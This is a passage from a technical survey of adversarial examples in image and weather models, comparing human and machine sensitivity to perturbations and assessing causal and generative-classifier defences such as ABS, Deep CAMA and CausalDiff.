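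As a control, Elsayed and colleagues added the same perturbation upside down, which changed the predictions of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the controls. Another test used pictures that showed neither option, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". Viewers chose the attacker's class more than half the time, so the perturbation did more than make the pictures harder to recognise.

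Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report a first experiment with the same design and group sizes, and apparently the same data. The perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. They also gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. The error rate was 13.5% on attacked pictures and 8.9% on controls. They acknowledge that some of the effect may come from perturbations covering important parts of the animal.

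Their main experiments used smaller budgets, from 2 to 16 brightness steps, and had no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two copies of the same picture side by side, each perturbed to push the networks towards a different wrong class. For example, they might be asked which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. At every budget, people tended to choose the copy perturbed towards the class named in the question, about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Their choices shifted when the question named the other class, so they weren't just picking the more distorted copy.

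At the smallest budget, people chose the answer the attack was designed to favour 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. People also made few errors when classifying a single attacked picture, even at 16 steps.

People are at least slightly sensitive to adversarial perturbations. But annotators usually answer "what is this?" rather than "which of these is more like a cat?", and small perturbations rarely change their answer to the first question. A causal graph has an arrow wherever there is any effect, however small, so a pattern that sways one annotator in a thousand counts as content. People and networks differ here mainly in how much weight they give the pattern, and the arrows do not show that weight.

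### Guessing what the machine saw

A separate dispute concerns images that look like nonsense to people but networks classify confidently. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments with 1,800 people. Most participants had to guess which label a machine had given an image. With two labels to choose from, they matched the machine 74% of the time. With 48 labels, 88% of participants did better than chance.

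In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected to that last measure. It counts a person who matches the machine on 2 of 48 images as agreeing with it, and about 45% of blindfolded participants would also count as agreeing. They instead calculated the average share of matches, which was about 10%, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on half of the images or more.

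Only some of Zhou and Firestone's adversarial images are slightly altered natural inputs. One such set had 100 handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, and people had to pick the machine's answer from the nine wrong digits. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that people picked correctly 16% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

Dujmović and colleagues also ran their own experiments, including one in which people chose labels for images such as a fluorescent orange curve that the machine had labelled "volcano". When the wrong options were random, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong options also fitted the picture ("lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the volcano), they chose it 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People evidently saw the orange curve but did not find it specific to volcanoes. Dujmović and colleagues conclude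 that networks often rely on "visual features that humans can see but ignore".

That conclusion fits the results better than a claim of broad agreement does. Zhou and Firestone explain part of the gap by noting that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. People distinguish these two judgements, but a classifier has to pick a label either way. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known panda photograph that a network labels a gibbon after a tiny perturbation.

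A forced choice blurs this distinction because people, like the classifier, must pick a label even when they recognise nothing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) therefore adds a "Cannot tell" button to the ten class labels, so that lucky guesses on badly degraded images do not count as recognition. Lucky guesses cannot explain the consistent bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found, but because their participants had to choose, we cannot tell how many saw nothing cat-like in either omelette image.

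### Annotators who disagree

So far "the annotator" has been a single function f, but people can label the same image differently. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated digits near networks' decision boundaries, such as a figure between a 3 and a 7. They analysed 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images, and more than half of them received clearly mixed answers.

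The disagreement was partly systematic. A model adjusted to one person predicted that person's answers about 5 percentage points better than a model adjusted to the whole group, and the adjustment helped for 241 of the 246 people. Wei and colleagues then used pairs of these individual models to make images meant to be read differently by two particular people, and the images succeeded more often than a random baseline. They were new drawings rather than slightly perturbed versions of existing ones, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary attacks.

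When the label is a human judgement, the argument against confounding also depends on how images are assigned to annotators. If each image goes to a randomly chosen annotator, differences between annotators only add noise. But if one group labels the photographs from one source and another group labels the rest, the source affects both the image and the label, and P(Y | X) no longer equals P(Y | do(X)).

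### Response, object or rule

Content could be whatever determines the annotator's response, the object in the picture, or the outcome of an institution's rule for assigning labels. These usually coincide, but they differ for one of Elsayed and colleagues' pictures, a perturbed image of a spider that people often took for a snake when they saw it briefly.

| What fixes the label | Label of the picture | The perturbation is |
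|---|---|---|
| Response after a brief look | often "snake" | content |
| Response with unlimited time | "spider" | style, or very nearly |
| The object photographed | "spider" | style |
| Rule: keep the clean photograph's label | "spider" | style, by stipulation |
| Rule: discard pictures that annotators dispute | none, if they dispute it | neither |

Elsayed and colleagues reject people's responses as the standard of correctness. If the right answer were whatever people say, nobody could make an adversarial example for people, because changing their answer would also change the right answer. They compare labelling an image with deciding whether a number is prime, where the correct answer doesn't depend on what a hurried person says. In practice, they keep the clean photograph's label and assume that the perturbation is too small to change the true class. The standard attack formula relies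 on the same assumption, since it holds the label y fixed while the input x changes.

For photographs, the most natural standard for the label is the object shown, which even a careful annotator can misidentify. Suppose a tumour leaves a trace on an X-ray that is too faint for any radiologist to see. The trace is style if the label is the radiologist's reading, but content if the label comes from a biopsy, in which case a network is right to use it. This matters for the non-robust features that Mouton and colleagues found in medical images, since some could be real signs of disease that people cannot see.

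But for some images, there is no fact about what object they show. Elsayed and colleagues note that a perturbed photograph is probably no longer a photograph of any real scene. An ambiguous drawing is a clearer case. In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026), people judged each of 300 pictures as a duck or a rabbit. For a picture halfway between the two, their responses are the only basis for a label.

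The institution's rule is the best guide to a dataset's causal graph, because that rule assigned Y. It can also be quite unlike human judgement. Arjovsky and colleagues test their method on Colored MNIST, where the rule assigns class 0 to the digits 0–4 and class 1 to the digits 5–9, then flips a quarter of the labels at random. They then colour each digit to match the final label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, with red for class 1 and green for class 0. In the test set, the colour matches only 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, while their method reached 70.8% and 66.9%.

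Here P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) differ. In an equal mix of the two training sets, a green digit from 5 to 9 belongs to class 1 only 35% of the time, because the green is evidence that its label was flipped. If someone paints digits from 5 to 9 green by hand, 75% of them belong to class 1. No annotator could have produced these labels, since the random flips are not visible in the digit's shape. If people relabelled the same pictures by reading the digits, colour would add no information about the label beyond what the shape provides, and the two probabilities would be equal.

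## Are classifiers vulnerable because they infer causes from effects?

If the label of a handwritten digit is what the writer meant to draw, classifying the image means inferring a cause from its effect, which is called anticausal learning. Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, suggested that this direction may be what makes classifiers vulnerable. The mechanisms that turn causes into effects are properties of nature, so they should be fairly robust, and a model that learns such a mechanism should be robust too. Adversarial examples should then be "impossible, or at least harder to find" when a model predicts effects from causes. Kilbertus and colleagues had made this argument at greater length in 2018, when they knew of only one attack outside anticausal learning.

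The hypothesis does not involve style, so it would apply even to a dataset in which only content predicted the label. It could therefore be right even if the confounding explanation is wrong, and vice versa.

### Stable mechanisms and unstable inverses

The argument starts from the independence of cause and mechanism, the principle that P(effect | cause) stays the same whatever distribution the causes come from, while P(cause | effect) usually changes. Suppose a test detects 90% of infections and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. These rates describe how infection produces test results, and they don't depend on how common the infection is. But if half the population is infected, 90% of people who test positive are infected, and if only 1% of the population is infected, that figure falls to 8%.

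This explains why an anticausal predictor can fail in a new population. An attack, however, alters a single input while the population stays the same. To explain attacks, Kilbertus and colleagues rely on a second premise, that inverse problems are often ill-posed, meaning that a tiny change in the effect can greatly change the inferred cause. For example, if a mechanism multiplies its cause by 0.01, the inverse multiplies the effect by 100, so an error of 0.01 in the effect changes the inferred cause by 1.

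By the same arithmetic, predicting the effect is the fragile task if the mechanism multiplies its cause by 100. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that natural laws are continuous, but a continuous function can be arbitrarily steep. They also point out that factoring a number is much harder than multiplying primes. This shows that an inverse can be hard to compute, which is a different problem from instability. They accept that some inverses are easy, especially when the goal is a coarse property such as a digit's class.

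The argument also holds only if the network has identified the mechanism. A network might match the mechanism on the training data but differ from it elsewhere. Suppose the true mechanism is y = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. A model that computes 50x₁ − 49x₂ makes no errors on such data. If an attacker raises x₁ by 0.01 and lowers x₂ by 0.01, the prediction rises by 0.99, while the true value rises by 0.01. The model is fragile even though it predicts an effect from its cause and the mechanism is stable. Training that favours small weights would avoid this particular rule, but predicting in the causal direction does not exclude it.

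### Searching through every possible cause

Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a classifier that "cannot be fooled". It requires a known, deterministic causal model f and a finite list of possible causes. To classify an observation e, it runs f on each cause in turn until it finds a c with f(c) = e, then returns the label of c. If nothing matches, it returns no label. For photographs, f could be a realistic 3D renderer, and the possible causes could be a library of objects, each seen from every angle. No rendering of a teapot will match a picture of a cat, so an attacker cannot get the cat classified as a teapot.

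The proof is very short because it relies on strong assumptions. The renderer must be exactly right, and Kilbertus and colleagues grant that an attacker could exploit its imperfections. Someone must already have listed and labelled all the causes. Causes with different labels must never produce the same image, so a 7 with a short bar that matches someone's 1 pixel for pixel would break the guarantee. The proof also doesn't use the fact that f is causal, since the same search works for any function that one can run forwards.

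For adversarial examples, the worst problem is that the procedure requires an exact match. If an attacker changes one pixel of the cat photograph by one brightness step, probably no rendering will match it, and the procedure will fail to recognise the cat, although it won't mislabel it. Kilbertus and colleagues think it is correct to refuse to label an extensively manipulated image, but most attacks make changes that nobody can see.

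A more useful version would choose the class whose rendering is nearest to the input. If renderings of different classes are always at least 2r apart, an attack smaller than r on a rendered image cannot change the answer. This guarantee comes from the gap between classes under the chosen distance and does not depend on the direction of causation. Finding a distance that matches human judgements of similarity would already solve most of the original problem.

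### Attacks on weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is a good test of the hypothesis because today's atmosphere causes tomorrow's. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) attacks GenCast, a Google system that uses the two latest states of the global atmosphere to predict the next, in 12-hour steps. Each state has more than 5 million values on a grid of 65,160 points. The attacker adds small errors to both input states to make GenCast produce a chosen forecast for two days later.

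To imitate control of a single satellite, they limited the added noise to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, the usual gap between a short-range forecast and the state that meteorologists later reconstruct. They attacked forecasts for 100 populated places at random times in 2022. On average, noise of about 0.08% was enough to make GenCast predict extreme wind or temperature, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain. At the 0.25% limit, the attack raised the predicted wind speed by 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 °C and the rainfall by 221 mm over 12 hours. The attack could also hide real events. In a test on Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, the altered forecast showed no rain in the target region.

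In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) also steered learned weather models towards chosen forecasts, using inputs close to the originals. The 2018 remark that attacks were almost all on anticausal tasks is therefore out of date. Kilbertus and colleagues knew of one exception, an attack on an image-generating model, but argued that it really targeted the part that infers causes from images. That argument doesn't apply to GenCast, because Imgrund and colleagues altered the state of the atmosphere after the anticausal stage of forecasting, in which meteorologists infer that state from scattered measurements.

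It is less clear that GenCast got the physics wrong. The atmosphere itself amplifies small differences, so the altered state might really have led to different weather. The perturbation's small size does not rule this out, because the attack concentrates it in the most sensitive direction, while ordinary errors point in random directions. If ordinary errors in 5 million values are independent, a perturbation 400 times smaller overall can still be about five or six times larger along that one direction. Running a physics-based model from the same altered state could settle the question.

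Either answer would count against the general hypothesis. If the perturbation had little effect on the physics-based model, GenCast would be a fragile model of a stable mechanism. If it produced the same storm, the mechanism would be unstable in the causal direction. The weaker claim, that such attacks are harder to find, has some support, because two earlier attack methods failed to produce extreme wind or rain. But Imgrund and colleagues attribute the difficulty to GenCast's randomness and its 40 processing steps per prediction, which anticausal models can also have.

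Networks trained on annotators' labels may be a more familiar counterexample, since the image causes the label there and attacks are still easy to find. If this is because the networks approximate the annotators poorly, then the poor approximation explains the vulnerability, not the causal direction.

### Classifying a digit by trying to draw it

The hypothesis also suggests defending classifiers on anticausal tasks by learning the stable direction, from label to image, and then working backwards to the label. A generative classifier does this with Bayes' rule, p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y), where y is the label and x the image. It estimates how probable the image would be under each label.

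Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a classifier of this kind called analysis by synthesis (ABS). They trained ten variational autoencoders, one per digit. A variational autoencoder has a decoder that turns a short code z into an image and an encoder that guesses the code from the image. The encoder is an ordinary network that an attacker could fool, so ABS doesn't use it at test time. Instead, it tries 8,000 random codes for each digit and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. Up to a constant, the score for digit y is

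$$\ell_y^*(x) = \max_z \left[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert G_y(z)-x\rVert_2^2 - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(z,\sigma I)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\right]$$

where G_y(z) is the drawing that the decoder makes from z. The first term rewards drawings that resemble the input, and the second penalises unusual codes. If an attacker moves the image by a distance ε, its distance to any drawing changes by at most ε, so the scores cannot jump. From this, Schott and colleagues calculated an average guaranteed ℓ2 robustness of 0.69, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method based on adversarial training. (The calculation assumes that the search finds the best code.)

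They attacked ABS in many ways and counted an image as correctly classified only if every attack within the budget failed:

| Model | Clean | ℓ2 budget 1.5 | ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Adversarially trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
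| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS, pixels rounded | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Schölkopf cites ABS as support for the hypothesis, but the results in the table are mixed. ABS almost completely fails when an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.3. Rounding the pixels fixes most of this, but it also raises an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64%. ABS does best against ℓ2 attacks, and ℓ2 is the distance built into its score. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares the input with stored digits, gets 53% on the same attacks without any model of how digits arise. However, it gets only 34% when the attacker changes 12 pixels, while ABS gets 78%, so the learned drawings seem to help.

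Most images that fool ABS look like something between two digits, while the perturbations that fool the adversarially trained network make little sense to people. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that attackers cannot compute ordinary gradients through the search, which may make ABS look more robust than it is. They therefore included attacks that need only the model's outputs, as well as one designed for ABS.

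On CIFAR-10, a preliminary version got only 54% of clean images right.

### Why a nearly correct model can still fail

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) proved that a generative classifier can be almost perfect and still be easy to attack. The construction works for many settings, and this example uses invented numbers that fit it. The data has 1,000 dimensions and two equally common classes. Class 0 lies almost entirely in a thin shell between radius 1 and 1.1, with one example in 10,000 inside radius 1. Class 1 lies almost entirely between radius 2 and 3, with one example in 100 million inside radius 1. A point inside radius 1 therefore almost certainly belongs to class 0.

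The model describes class 1 perfectly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball of radius 1.1. In 1,000 dimensions, the part inside radius 1 makes up about 4 × 10⁻⁴² of that ball's volume, so the model's distribution is nearly correct. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is below 0.005 in both directions. But inside radius 1, the model gives class 0 so little probability that it classifies points there as class 1. An attacker can move almost any class 0 example there with a change of at most 0.1, and so cause errors on nearly half of the data. The model also assigns the moved points higher probability than the originals, so they don't stand out as unlikely inputs.

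The search procedure of Kilbertus and colleagues assumes an exact causal model, and this example shows that a nearly exact one guarantees little. The model's error occurs where there is almost no data, so ordinary training would hardly penalise it.

Fetaya and colleagues found a similar contrast in practice. They trained generative classifiers called flow models, which can calculate an image's probability exactly. The best reached 99.3% clean accuracy on MNIST and 84.0% on CIFAR-10. An attack on these models counted as successful only if the image was misclassified and was probable enough to pass as real. One attack that needs no gradients never succeeded on MNIST and always succeeded on CIFAR-10. The models gave a blend of two MNIST digits a much lower probability than a real digit, but a blend of two CIFAR-10 photographs a higher probability than either photograph.

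Part of the problem is that the label contributes little to a generative model's training objective. Such a model uses about 10,800 bits to describe a CIFAR-10 image, and knowing which of the ten classes the image belongs to can save at most 3.3 of them. A flow model trained only to make the data probable reached just 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the better models needed additional measures to improve classification.

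### Adapting to a manipulation at test time

Deep CAMA adds a separate cause for manipulations to a generative classifier. During training on clean images, Zhang, Zhang and Li fix this cause at a null value, do(m=0), so the model must account for each image using only the digit and the handwriting. At test time, the model estimates the manipulation from the image and then compares the ten possible digits.

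It can also adapt to unlabeled test images through fine-tuning. This updates only the parts of the network that handle the manipulation, not the parts that describe how the digit and the handwriting shape the image. The update raises the probability the model assigns to the test images, summed over all ten possible labels. If every test digit is too far to the right, for example, the model can learn the shift without relearning what a 7 looks like.

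On vertically shifted digits, Deep CAMA was only slightly better than an ordinary network before fine-tuning, but clearly better after fine-tuning on as little as 1% of the shifted test images. Fine-tuning on horizontal shifts also helped with vertical ones, but fine-tuning on vertical shifts made no difference to horizontal ones. An ordinary network trained on one kind of shift could get worse at the other. Zhang, Zhang and Li explicitly do not claim that generative models handle new manipulations better without fine-tuning, so the shift results are mostly evidence that Deep CAMA can adapt to new shifts when fine-tuned.

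A test on synthetic tables of measurements comes closer to isolating the effect of causal knowledge. Deep CAMA is given a causal graph that specifies which variables are effects of the label and which are co-parents, the other causes of those effects. When Zhang, Zhang and Li swapped one effect with one co-parent in the graph, Deep CAMA remained competitive with the version using the correct graph. With more swaps, it became much less robust. The correct graph therefore helps, at least when the data come from a known graph.

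Deep CAMA was much more robust than an ordinary network to gradient-based attacks on MNIST, even before fine-tuning, which added another 20 to 40 percentage points of accuracy. The attacker apparently did not adapt to the fine-tuning, and an attacker who knew about it might do better. Zhang, Zhang and Li tested photographs using only the aeroplanes and frogs in CIFAR-10, because similar generative classifiers classified less than half of the full ten-class dataset correctly. Deep CAMA reached 88.85% clean accuracy on the two classes, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary network. It resisted attacks better, but large perturbations defeated the fine-tuning.

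### CausalDiff

Diffusion models generate much better photographs than the models behind ABS and Deep CAMA. They learn to remove noise from images step by step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CausalDiff*, combined one with the same graph as CausalAdv, in which content and style are independent. An encoder maps each training image to a content vector C and a style vector S, and the diffusion model learns to rebuild the image from both. (The original notation is S for content and Z for style.) The training objective is to maximise

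$$I(X;C,S) + I(Y;C) - I(C;S) - \lambda\, I(X;C,S)$$

where I is mutual information, the amount of information that two variables share. The first term rewards vectors that allow a good reconstruction of the image X, and the second rewards content that predicts the label Y. The third penalises overlap between content and style. The last, weighted by λ, stops the vectors from storing every detail. It pulls against the first term, and in practice the two become separate losses, one for reconstruction and one for keeping the vectors close to a simple prior distribution.

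This objective does not distinguish causes of the label from other things that predict it. In the earlier example, a faint mark matched the true class 90% of the time without affecting it. Storing the mark in C would help predict the label, while storing it in S would create overlap between S and C. The objective therefore favours treating the mark as content, which is the mistake a causal defence should prevent.

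At test time, CausalDiff first "purifies" the image by nudging it towards images that are more probable under the diffusion model. It then searches for the content and style that best reconstruct the purified image, and classifies using only the content. The search is a practical version of the one Kilbertus and colleagues proposed, in which an encoder provides a starting point and a learned model is used to check it.

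Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested CausalDiff on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and with StAdv, an attack that slightly bends the image instead of changing pixel values independently.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack ℓ∞ | AutoAttack ℓ2 | StAdv | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% | 47.85% |
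| Score-based generative classifier | 95.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Deep CAMA | 32.19% | 3.38% | 5.53% | 27.54% | 12.15% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% | 82.38% |
| CausalDiff | 90.23% | 83.01% | 86.33% | 89.84% | 86.39% |
| CausalDiff without purification | 91.21% | 69.14% | 84.96% | 91.21% | 81.77% |
| CausalDiff without the search for content and style | 83.20% | 74.61% | 75.59% | 82.23% | 77.48% |

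The score-based classifier is the clearest evidence against the simple form of the hypothesis. It models how labels produce images and gets 95% of clean images right, but it gets every attacked image wrong. The Robust Diffusion Classifier also models images given their labels. It purifies its inputs but doesn't separate content from style, and it comes within about four points of CausalDiff's average. Separating content from style may account for some of that difference, but the two systems differ in other ways.

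Without purification, CausalDiff does slightly worse than adversarial training against the ℓ∞ attack, the kind used in that training. It does better against other attacks, especially StAdv, which almost completely defeats adversarial training. This makes it useful against unfamiliar attacks, whether or not the content it learns is causal.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of separating content from style more directly in a small experiment on artificial data. They generated 2,000 points from their own graph, so the conditions favoured their method. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 0% at a PGD budget of 1.2. At a budget of 6.4, a model that produced both data and label from a single latent vector kept 61.4% accuracy, and one with separate content and style kept at least 71.8%. Most of the gain came from modelling how the data arose, and about ten points came from separating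 content and style.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, CausalDiff had higher robust accuracy than the Robust Diffusion Classifier (56.25% compared with 53.12%) but much lower clean accuracy (65.62% compared with 80.47%). Zhang, Chen and colleagues suspect that CausalDiff needed more training images and a stronger diffusion model.

### How reliable are the robustness figures?

Defences that use diffusion models are hard to test. They add random noise and run a network many times, so computing the gradient takes a lot of memory, and the gradient changes from run to run. An attack that uses a poor gradient may fail even when an adversarial example exists. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), one thorough re-evaluation found that earlier work had overestimated the gains from diffusion models, and another measured robust accuracy at 45.83%. *AMRM-Pure*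 (2026) reports that AutoAttack tends to overestimate how robust these defences are when it lacks good gradients. The paper's own evaluation therefore uses exact gradients through the whole diffusion process, with 200 steps of PGD and averaging over 20 random runs.

CausalDiff's own comparisons show how much a defence's score can depend on the attack. DiffPure, an earlier purification method, scored 81.40% under an attack that approximates the difficult gradients and 53.12% under AutoAttack, both at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. CausalDiff scored 88.48% and 83.01% on the same two attacks. Its result is more credible because Zhang, Chen and colleagues passed gradients through all three steps of their system. But 83.01% is almost eight points above the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey of the RobustBench leaderboard, so the result should hold up under longer attacks with more averaging before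 anyone relies on it.

More recent work has not replaced adversarial training with generative classifiers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) says that diffusion-based classifiers show humanlike patterns of error and resist both spurious correlations and attacks. But it notes that the competitive models on RobustBench rely on adversarial training, and it uses diffusion models to improve that training, which avoids the computation needed to run them at test time.

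Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, compared the two directions more evenly by adversarially training both a generative classifier and an ordinary one of similar capacity. The two performed about equally well on clean images and under perturbations of limited size, but the generative classifier did much better when test perturbations were larger than those used in training. If inferring causes directly from effects were the main source of vulnerability, we would expect the ordinary classifier to do worse at the smaller sizes too.

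## Small perturbations compared with interventions on content or style

Benchmarks measure robustness to small pixel changes, while causal accounts describe attacks in terms of style. Small pixel changes and style changes overlap very little, so results about one may not carry over to the other. Keeping pixel changes small rules out most changes of style but can still allow some changes of content. Most of the directions in which the pixels can change correspond to neither style nor content.

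### Three directions in a linear model

Suppose an image x depends on content c and style s as follows:

$$x = a\,c\,u + b\,s\,v$$

Both c and s are +1 or −1, and the label is c. The vectors u and v are fixed, perpendicular pixel patterns of length 1. In this invented example, a = 0.1 and b = 10, so the content is faint and the style is bold. The attacker can change the image by at most 0.2 in ℓ2 norm.

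A perturbation of length 0.2 along u changes c by 0.2/0.1 = 2, which is enough to flip it from +1 to −1. The result is exactly the image that the opposite content would have produced. A perturbation of the same length along v changes s by 0.2/10 = 0.02. To flip the style, the attacker would have to move the image by 20, a hundred times the allowed length.

An image the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, which leaves 3,070 directions at right angles to both u and v. A perturbation along one of these, n, changes neither content nor style and gives an image that no values of c and s could have produced.

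In this example, style matches the label in 90% of images, and we compare three classifiers that each predict the sign of a score. The test keeps the original label, as benchmarks do.

| Score | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 budget 0.05 | ℓ2 budget 0.2 | Attacker sets the style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u·x (content) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| v·x (style) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| u·x + 3n·x | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

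The first classifier ignores style, as a causal defence should. It scores 0% at the larger budget only because the attacker has changed the content and the test still uses the original label. The second relies entirely on style, yet no attack within either budget affects it. So a classifier can depend on style without being vulnerable to small perturbations.

The third classifier is vulnerable even though it doesn't use style. Since n·x is 0 for every natural image, the classifier's extra weight on n never causes a mistake on clean data. But a perturbation of 0.05 along n, too small to flip the content, changes the classifier's score from 0.1 to −0.05.

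### Content that changes within the budget

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the first case in real classifiers. An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer but not the true label. In an *invariance-based adversarial example*, the true label changes and the model's answer does not:

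$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \ne O(x), \qquad O(x^*) \ne \bot, \qquad \|x^*-x\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here f is the classifier and O is an oracle that gives the true label, in practice a group of people. The symbol ⊥ means the image has no valid label, so ruining the picture does not produce an adversarial example.

To make such examples from MNIST digits, they slightly rotated and shifted images of other digits, found the one closest to the original, and used it to guide the perturbation. They also edited some digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, 37% of the automated attacks and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. Another automated attack, which changed about 26 of the 784 pixels, with no limit on how much each could change,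 succeeded 55% of the time.

One defence they tested came with a proof that it would classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any perturbation of up to 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the automated examples, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original label remains correct.

Other defences had the same problem. Among automated examples that changed people's answers at a budget of 0.4, an undefended network matched people's new answers on 51%. ABS, the classifier based on reconstructing each digit, matched them on 18%, and the version of ABS with rounded pixels on 8%. Models that resist small perturbations may therefore fail to respond to changes that matter.

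Tramèr and colleagues explain how a classifier that ignores such changes can still do well on ordinary test images. It can rely on "overly robust" features, which predict the label in a dataset but are harder to change than the content. In their simplified model, a variable x₁ = z/2 determines the true class z, which is +1 or −1. A second variable, x₂, is also +1 or −1. It has little to do with the class in general, but it matches z almost every time in the dataset because of how people select and clean the data. An attacker who can change each variable by up to 0.99 can flip the sign of x₁ but not of x₂, so a classifier that uses only x₂ looks highly robust.

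In causal terms, x₂ is a bold style variable correlated with the label, like s in the linear model. They suggest that the number of bright pixels plays this role in MNIST, where it predicts the digit 8 fairly well.

A budget of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual 8/255, so the MNIST results don't show that content changes under standard attacks on photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) looks for such changes in CIFAR-10 at the usual budget. The paper's best adversarially trained model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified these attacked images, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because too few of the four recognised the original class. For 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people chose the same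 wrong class.

They estimate that people would classify about 90% of all the attacked images correctly, assuming people made no mistakes on the images the model got right. The study is small, and people also made errors on the clean versions, but it suggests that a few per cent of the images in the standard benchmark may have the wrong label. Excluding the invalid images raised the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

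Whether an attack changes content depends partly on the network it targets. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people perturbed photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. At an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations made with an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, while those made with an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of them. When the attack aimed at a particular wrong category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

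This budget is fairly large. It allows a change of about 20 brightness steps in each of a picture's 150,528 values if spread evenly. But both kinds of perturbation had the same budget, so size alone cannot determine whether a perturbation changes content. An ordinary network can be fooled in many directions that people ignore, so an attack on it can usually succeed without changing what they see. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to many of those directions, so the attacks that still work are more likely to change the content.

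Classifiers can also ignore much larger changes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that can run backwards, from its final layer to an image. Some variables in that layer determine the class probabilities, and the rest don't affect them. They combined the variables that determine the probabilities from one image with the remaining variables from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

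Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough information to predict the label but not for using all of it. Their changes to images show that a network can classify ordinary images correctly while ignoring most of what people use to recognise the object. Because these changes have no size limit, they do not show what happens within a norm ball.

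Distance is also a poor measure of how much content an image has lost. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* describes large perturbations of CIFAR-10 images designed to keep a network's classification unchanged. At an ℓ2 distance of 16, the network classified every image correctly, while a second network classified only 48.5% correctly. Random noise of the same size reduced the second network's accuracy further, to about 15%.

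### Style changes that exceed the budget

Many ordinary style changes are far too large for the usual norm ball. Moving a white digit on a black background one pixel to the right changes some pixels along its edges from 0 to 1. This is about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255, although the digit looks almost the same. Rotations have a similar effect, and a new background can change most of the pixels in a photograph.

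Networks often fail when an image's texture or background changes. In the CausalAdv paper, Zhang and colleagues cite work by Geirhos and colleagues as evidence that changing an image's texture strongly affects a network's predictions. For backgrounds, Cai and colleagues give the example of a car floating in space, which people still recognise but a network classifies as a satellite.

Adversarial training within a norm ball does not guarantee robustness to changes like these. StAdv and the CADE attack on faces, both described earlier, often fooled adversarially trained networks.

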